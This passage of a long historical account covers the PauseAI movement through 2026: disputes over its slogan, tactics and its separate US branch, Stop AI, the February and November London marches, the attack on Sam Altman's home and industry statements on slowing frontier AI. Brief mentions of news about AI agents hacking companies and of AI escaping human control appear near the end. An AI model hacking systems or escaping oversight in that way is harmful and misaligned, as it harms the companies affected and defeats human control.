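The claim about PauseAI was mostly wrong. Meindertsma had called for an international agreement from the beginning, and his Manifund appeal described the goal as a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes later insisted that PauseAI's demand was "never a unilateral pause". But "never" is too strong, because the national pauses Meindertsma and Barten had suggested for the United States and Britain would have come before the treaty. People could also easily have got the wrong impression from protests outside a single company's offices, whatever the leaflets said about treaties.

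### The name and the chants

Some people objected to the words "pause AI". One commenter thought that publicly supporting a pause makes it easy for opponents to accuse someone of wanting to throw away America's main technological lead, even if that person would settle for much less, and that requests for basic reporting and transparency were harder to argue against. Another replied that there is little downside to calling a pause the best solution while admitting that it is not politically feasible, and that dismissing the idea makes every smaller proposal look more extreme.

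Both could have cited SB 1047, a California AI safety bill far milder than a pause. The commenter who wanted modest demands recalled that the bill had failed and that opponents had lied about it a great deal. Modest wording evidently did not protect it, so the slogan is a less convincing explanation for political defeat.

Criticism of PauseAI's conduct was often vaguer. On the EA Forum, one member accused the group of "juvenile stunts" and of calling AI executives evil. When asked for evidence, the member shared a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was "reckless". Nobody in the video called anyone evil. The member admitted they might have misremembered but maintained that the point was right in spirit. Another reader thought "reckless" was rather mild for a protest.

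An advocate of professional policy work compared PauseAI to a beginner who wanders onto the pitch during a professional football match, forcing the other players to spend their energy preventing mistakes instead of scoring. A PauseAI supporter answered that none of the professionals was even trying to score, and that some were colluding with the other side. The reply was "That's just completely false. Sorry I can't say more." The supporter thought this secrecy was part of the problem. It does put the inside strategy at a disadvantage in such arguments, because its practitioners ask for trust based on work they can't describe, while anyone can watch a protest on YouTube and judge it.

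The charge that PauseAI was careless with the truth is more serious. A LessWrong critic thought its page on risks simply listed every bad thing one could find about AI. A defender answered that studies of protest showed no sign that such small flaws make campaigns backfire. But as the critic said, some people will not endorse claims they think dubious, even if the claims don't harm the campaign. The donor who worried about the French group shared this concern, as did Meindertsma when he promised to give organisers guidance.

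One supporter of PauseAI US admitted to feeling "kind of silly" about it, because protests lack the prestige of research and long policy reports. This is better evidence that distaste played a role than the guesses made in 2023, because the supporter was describing their own reluctance.

### Two organisations with one name

Many complaints about PauseAI were really about Elmore. A safety researcher on LessWrong said he found her unpleasant to deal with and that she tended to accuse him unfairly of conspiring with AI companies. He said he could imagine being much more enthusiastic about another group with similar goals.

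The two organisations are legally separate. According to PauseAI, PauseAI US registered in California on 24 January 2024, three weeks before Meindertsma's Dutch foundation was established, and the British company is older than both. PauseAI says its national groups plan their own strategy and typically have their own legal entity. Meindertsma therefore had little formal control over what Elmore said.

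This answer did not satisfy outsiders. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, one reader predicted that each organisation's reputation would affect the other's for as long as they shared a name. Another, whom Elmore had repeatedly attacked on Twitter for attending a conference with Anthropic employees, said he would donate to neither organisation because both had refused his request to oppose her personal attacks. A PauseAI US employee defended her for telling people that it is wrong to work at AI companies, and another commenter, after reading her posts, thought it was probably good to have someone like her around. PauseAI's staff promised that Fournes would reply after his leave.

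Elmore and Meindertsma also explained the field's inaction differently. He thought people understood the danger but failed to feel it. She blamed salaries, status and the wish to stay friendly with the companies. Only her explanation faulted the listeners, which may be one reason why forum users directed their anger at her.

### Stop AI and the law

PauseAI does not let members do anything illegal, Transformer reported. The rule is partly meant to protect its reputation. Stop AI, whose name is easily confused with PauseAI's, was more confrontational and aimed direct action at OpenAI in 2025. Elmore said she had thrown Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts. She was replying to an EA Forum member who had blamed PauseAI for interrupting a talk and calling the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism a murderer. The member checked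 with a friend, learned that it had been Stop AI, and withdrew the accusation.

A more disruptive group may help moderate ones. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. She said the public disliked the tactic, but home insulation became a much more prominent issue and moderate groups then won policy changes. She warned that violence can instead discredit a whole movement. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by someone described as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

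PauseAI also lost some support because of its restraint. Trazzi, who had given it a small sum in 2024, left one of its short, sparsely attended protests frustrated. In 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. He told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company and that the way to get results is by "actually being annoying". A hunger strike is legal, so he was objecting more to how little PauseAI demanded of its members than to its rule against breaking the law.

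Meindertsma does not seem to have commented publicly on Stop AI. In his appeal to donors, he describes peaceful protests, letter-writing workshops, leaflets and talks, and worries more about bad messaging than about timidity. This puts his views close to those of the critics who wanted PauseAI to be careful, and far from Trazzi's.

### Whether PauseAI belonged to effective altruism

Elmore told the EA Forum that PauseAI "is not an EA organization" and that any chance of it becoming one ended in 2023 with Open Philanthropy's response. She described it as a coalition open to anyone who thinks a pause would be good. People worried about their jobs, for example, can join without accepting effective altruism. She was also angry. She had organised effective altruists at Harvard for years and felt that a group she called "kind of my extended family" had made her choose between them and doing the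 right thing. She said effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low attendance as a reason to dismiss the idea.

The movement was not fully united against Elmore. One forum member pointed out that PauseAI US had come close to winning money in the forum's 2024 donation election, in which readers vote on which charities to support, and that many of Elmore's posts had scored well. She answered that younger and less involved members liked the idea of a pause, and that the opposition came from the core community in the San Francisco area. Forum votes can't show whether she was right, because the people who make grants and hire staff are a small fraction of the voters.

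Others thought her tone was driving away people who agreed with her. She accused one commenter of threatening not to care about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. One of the commenter's colleagues objected that he had worked with a member of her staff on the case for grassroots lobbying of Congress. But a long-standing member was saddened that effective altruists had dismissed PauseAI, and recalled that in 2019 effective altruism had many enthusiastic people and struggled to find anything for them to do. Meindertsma had described PauseAI to Greenberg as a remedy for the same problem among the general public.

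Many of the organisers nevertheless came from effective altruism. Elmore's organising director had run an EA group at the University of Chicago, and Sophie Wucherer, Meindertsma's community manager, had run one in Maastricht. Meindertsma himself had no such background. He has made no known statement on whether PauseAI belongs to effective altruism. He kept recruiting from the movement and accepting its members' help while Elmore was breaking with it.

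## Larger marches and wider support for slowing AI, 2026

Meindertsma no longer ran PauseAI in 2026. A paid executive team had taken over in December 2025, with Maxime Fournes as chief executive. Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years building the French group without pay. Before the handover, around twenty people had shared the leadership, and different people came to each meeting. In February 2026, PauseAI listed Meindertsma as chair of the board, to which the executives report, and in May it still listed him as the foundation's contact.

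No public statement by Meindertsma from 2026 is known. The people who spoke for the movement that year were Fournes, his colleague Matilda da Rui, and Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK. It is unclear how far Meindertsma agreed with them.

### London, 28 February

PauseAI held its largest protest up to that point in London on 28 February. By its own count, 300 people marched between the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. A LessWrong member at their first protest also guessed 300, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 200 and 500. The marchers wanted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to support a "pause in principle", a global halt backed by a treaty. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said, roughly, that he thought he would support one.

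PauseAI shared the march with several other groups, mainly Pull The Plug. Pull The Plug says it is not against AI but wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about how Britain uses it.

The LessWrong member expected superintelligence to kill everyone but was otherwise optimistic about AI. They found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". One speaker complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, and people chanted for chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. The member liked Fournes's speech, did not think PauseAI had acted badly and might march with it again, but probably not alongside a group they disliked.

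Another attendee guessed from the sign-ups that Pull The Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was meant for the public, journalists and politicians, not for LessWrong, and that sharing the march had raised turnout without weakening the message much.

The volunteer may have underestimated that drawback. A third attendee complained that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction. Da Rui and Fournes later wrote that, at the citizens' assembly after the march, people worried about present-day harms had "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The same attendee disputed this. In the attendee's account, tables of about eight people listed their concerns and nobody seemed to change their mind. Extinction was on several lists because people who already feared it had come, and the organisers had agreed on the demand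 for a pause before the march.

The LessWrong member's description fits this better than PauseAI's. Three people at that table worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported agreeing that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. The assembly therefore gave PauseAI little evidence that joint marches win people over to a pause.

PauseAI's members have the same mixture of motives. A director of its Australian group estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI, and said the group works to keep its message to politicians focused on extinction. PauseAI's second international campaign of the year, "AI is not just coming for your job", used the topic of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophe.

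### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20. According to Fortune (2026), he also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had posted in PauseAI's public chat server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

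PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It said the suspect had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. He had posted 34 messages in about two years, none explicitly calling for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

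PauseAI argued that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but the suspect had access to such a movement for two years and apparently used only its chat server. One case isn't enough to tell whether campaigns about extinction prevent more violence than they inspire.

Citing the attack, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field had raised the alarm about extinction before building a coalition that could turn fear and anger into politics. Many people outside the field cheered the attack online, and an NBC News poll found that American voters felt worse about AI than about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The article recommended campaigning on jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and treating extinction as the end point of worries people already have. Alex McCoy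 of Humans First, an advocacy group, said that talk of extinction among rich technologists would not "get hundreds of people to show up to a protest".

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement addressing everyone's complaints would end up dropping the issue of extinction. He also thought a badly run popular movement could ruin the field's best assets, which were its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation. The February march partly supports his first point. But extinction had ranked last among the public's worries about AI before any such coalition existed, so keeping the campaign narrow had not made people care about it.

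### A constituency for politicians

Da Rui and Fournes gave PauseAI's own answer in their funding appeal that summer. They imagined an expert who convinces a member of the European Parliament that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The member does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and her voters write to her about other things. She lacks a constituency of voters who care enough about the issue to remember it at an election.

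Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the campaigners at their Brussels conference in February but asked for more public support. Asking for more support is also a polite way to turn campaigners down. An Australian volunteer heard something similar at a first meeting with a politician's office. A staff member said no constituent had ever raised AI, though surveys showed that most people were worried about it.

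Fournes added an argument from his time in finance. A fund manager keeps his clients if he loses money when everyone else does, but is ruined if he loses it alone. Politicians face the same risk if they take up an unusual cause, and a visible crowd makes doing so safer. This may explain the establishment's caution better than Meindertsma's theory that people in the field compartmentalize their fear, because people who fully feel the danger can still be deterred by the consequences of being wrong alone.

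Da Rui and Fournes named five conditions for an international pause:

- Public support visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing a treaty.
- Agreement among enough experts and other influential people that pausing is the responsible course.
- Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive.
- Technical and legal arrangements that are ready to use.
- An organisation able to turn a sudden opportunity, almost certainly a dramatic event, into political action.

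They thought PauseAI could help build public support, political will and readiness for a dramatic event. They left the rest mostly to credible experts and to policy organisations such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On this view, working with policymakers depends on public campaigning, because good proposals fail without voters' support.

They also called the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", and said they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They had chosen it partly because a movement needs one clear demand. Meindertsma had defended the pause much more directly, as a way to give researchers time. The newer argument is more flexible, but it revives Rob Miles's 2023 worry that campaigners will ask for whatever is easiest to campaign on.

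PauseAI's money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive, 50% more than its average annual spending since 2023, and about $1 million to expand as planned. To make its case for funding, it cited groups in more than 15 countries, around 200 volunteer applications a month and a German branch that had briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement in under two years. He gave no calculation to support this, and PauseAI's results so far were mostly meetings, emails and press coverage rather than laws.

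### Objections to the appeal

One donor thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not given, because companies develop frontier AI in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI operated in neither. An Australian member replied that governments elsewhere could press both powers to negotiate, and that proposals from a non-aligned country would not look like surrender to either. The donor still guessed that a treaty would be about three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers, but had no evidence for the figure. Another Australian, also a PauseAI director, had first put the chance of a pause treaty at 15% and thought recent events had raised it, though not to anywhere near 50%.

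The objection is especially hard to answer for the condition about major powers, because PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia and the American campaign belonged to Elmore's separate organisation.

A LessWrong reader passed on a worry from a private group chat that campaigners would build up a mass of political support for stopping AI, and that more skilful politicians or companies would then use it for their own ends. AI companies might set up a sham self-regulatory body, have governments give it authority over research, and use it to shut out rivals while continuing their own work. The reader compared this with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government created to restrain the railways and which, on some accounts, the railways used to suppress competition. The reader still favoured advocacy for a stop, but wanted PauseAI to plan for this danger.

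PauseAI replied that it was building a structured movement with a precise demand. National groups sign up to shared positions, and the international body can withdraw their right to use the name. An Australian director gave a small example of the system working. A volunteer had proposed ethical investment guidelines covering companies' contributions to extinction risk. Within minutes, a former climate campaigner from another country warned that a sham industry body could exploit the guidelines, and cited examples of greenwashing.

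These safeguards protect PauseAI's name better than its cause. The organisation can expel a branch that changes its message, but it can't control whom voters believe once they are frightened of AI. It also can't stop a government from calling a much weaker policy a "pause". The policy groups that draft treaties would have to guard against that, as PauseAI partly acknowledged.

Another reader noticed that the US government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without waiting for a mass movement. Fournes conceded that policymakers sometimes act without a public constituency, but argued that they will not sustain an international pause without one, because one executive can quickly reverse another's decisions. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI supports his argument.

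The most persistent complaint concerned PauseAI US, which the appeal mentioned only to say that it was separate. The critic who refused to donate to either organisation wrote that the appeal's history could not be complete or candid without explaining how the two had developed together. Da Rui answered that the relationship was not central to the appeal and that a fuller account would follow, though none seems to have appeared. The critic said this answer read as an attempt to manage the complaint, and expected no substantive reply.

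### From two protesters to about a thousand

The appeal turned out to be well timed. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the industry was ignoring the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. On 15 September PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to its campaign within days. Miller credited Coxon's warning, while Foot also mentioned news stories about AI agents hacking companies.

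Newspapers reported the warning differently. Foot wrote of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, whereas IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, a period that ends several years later. Miller called 10% "somewhat optimistic" if there was no pause. Claims with such early dates put the movement at risk of losing credibility, as forum members had feared in 2023.

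Miller told Foot that only he and Alistair Stewart had come to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023. This was probably the protest that the EA Forum page had advertised for up to 30 people. On 21 November 2026, PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street, where one placard described AI as the stupidest way to die. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the turnout at about 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported only "hundreds".

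Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion held their own march to Downing Street. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed copyright theft, misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage among the reasons to join. In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) reported that hundreds marched behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and put PauseAI's November crowd at around 1,000.

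These counts are too rough to show which march was larger, but they are evidence against McCoy's prediction. A march for a pause could draw hundreds of people without Pull The Plug as its main partner, at least after an Anthropic researcher's resignation had been widely reported. The crowd was still small compared with the tens of thousands who had signed up in September, although many of those people presumably lived far from London.

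It is unclear whether the appeal succeeded. The British group had said in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the international organisation could fund it only until the end of June and that it had no money after that. It was still protesting in September, and PauseAI was marching in November, after the October deadline. Evidently somebody paid or volunteers did more of the work, but no announcement of a large grant has been found.

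### Support for slowing down

Company leaders also moved towards slowing AI, though not towards PauseAI. Anthropic had already said publicly that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced systems. On 28 July, Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", along with senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that it asked for government help to build the tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement commits nobody to slowing down now, but its proposal to make a pause possible answers the old objection that one would be impossible to monitor.

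Amodei went further in September, a few days after Coxon resigned, when he published an essay on how and why companies and governments should work together to slow frontier AI before it escapes human control. In *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*, Miailhe, who co-founded the group AI Safety Connect, described Amodei's proposals as outside assessors working within companies, thresholds for AI capabilities and a path to joint standards. He thought this a strong start but said it could not come from one company. Other American technology executives backed Amodei's call.

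Joint standards would fall short of the treaty Meindertsma wanted. People who read Amodei's essay as a call for a pause also disagreed about whether a treaty could work. In NPO Radio 1's *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic*, the law professor Rob van den Hoven van Genderen suspected the American companies of wanting to keep control, as the nuclear powers had done under the non-proliferation treaty. He thought China would never join and that the United States would then refuse to pause. The philosopher Lode Lauwaert favoured a pause for very advanced AI and was more hopeful about a treaty, noting that countries had rejected human cloning before any scandal forced them to.

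Support for protest also grew within the AI safety field. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026. In February, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had met Senator Bernie Sanders. Transformer described this as a sharp turn by people who had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. Michaël Trazzi, not PauseAI, organised the March protest, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. About two years earlier, a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts had already found common complaints that the field was too insular and its arguments too theoretical.

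PauseAI gained less from this change than its leaders might have hoped. In the discussion of the appeal, a member of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, was puzzled that people supported slowing down or pausing but did not seem to want to associate with PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes replied that signatures and newsletter subscriptions were shallower than the organised commitment he was trying to build, and that ControlAI, another group in the comparison, had a budget about ten times as large. Both points are fair, but neither explains why people who sign such statements would avoid PauseAI.

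There is little evidence that PauseAI or Meindertsma caused the change in the companies. In September the companies seem to have influenced PauseAI instead, since Coxon's resignation brought it a surge of recruits. Louise Haigh, Britain's first secretary of state, responded on the day of the Downing Street protest that the government should "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI, which were similar to warnings PauseAI had been issuing for more than three years.
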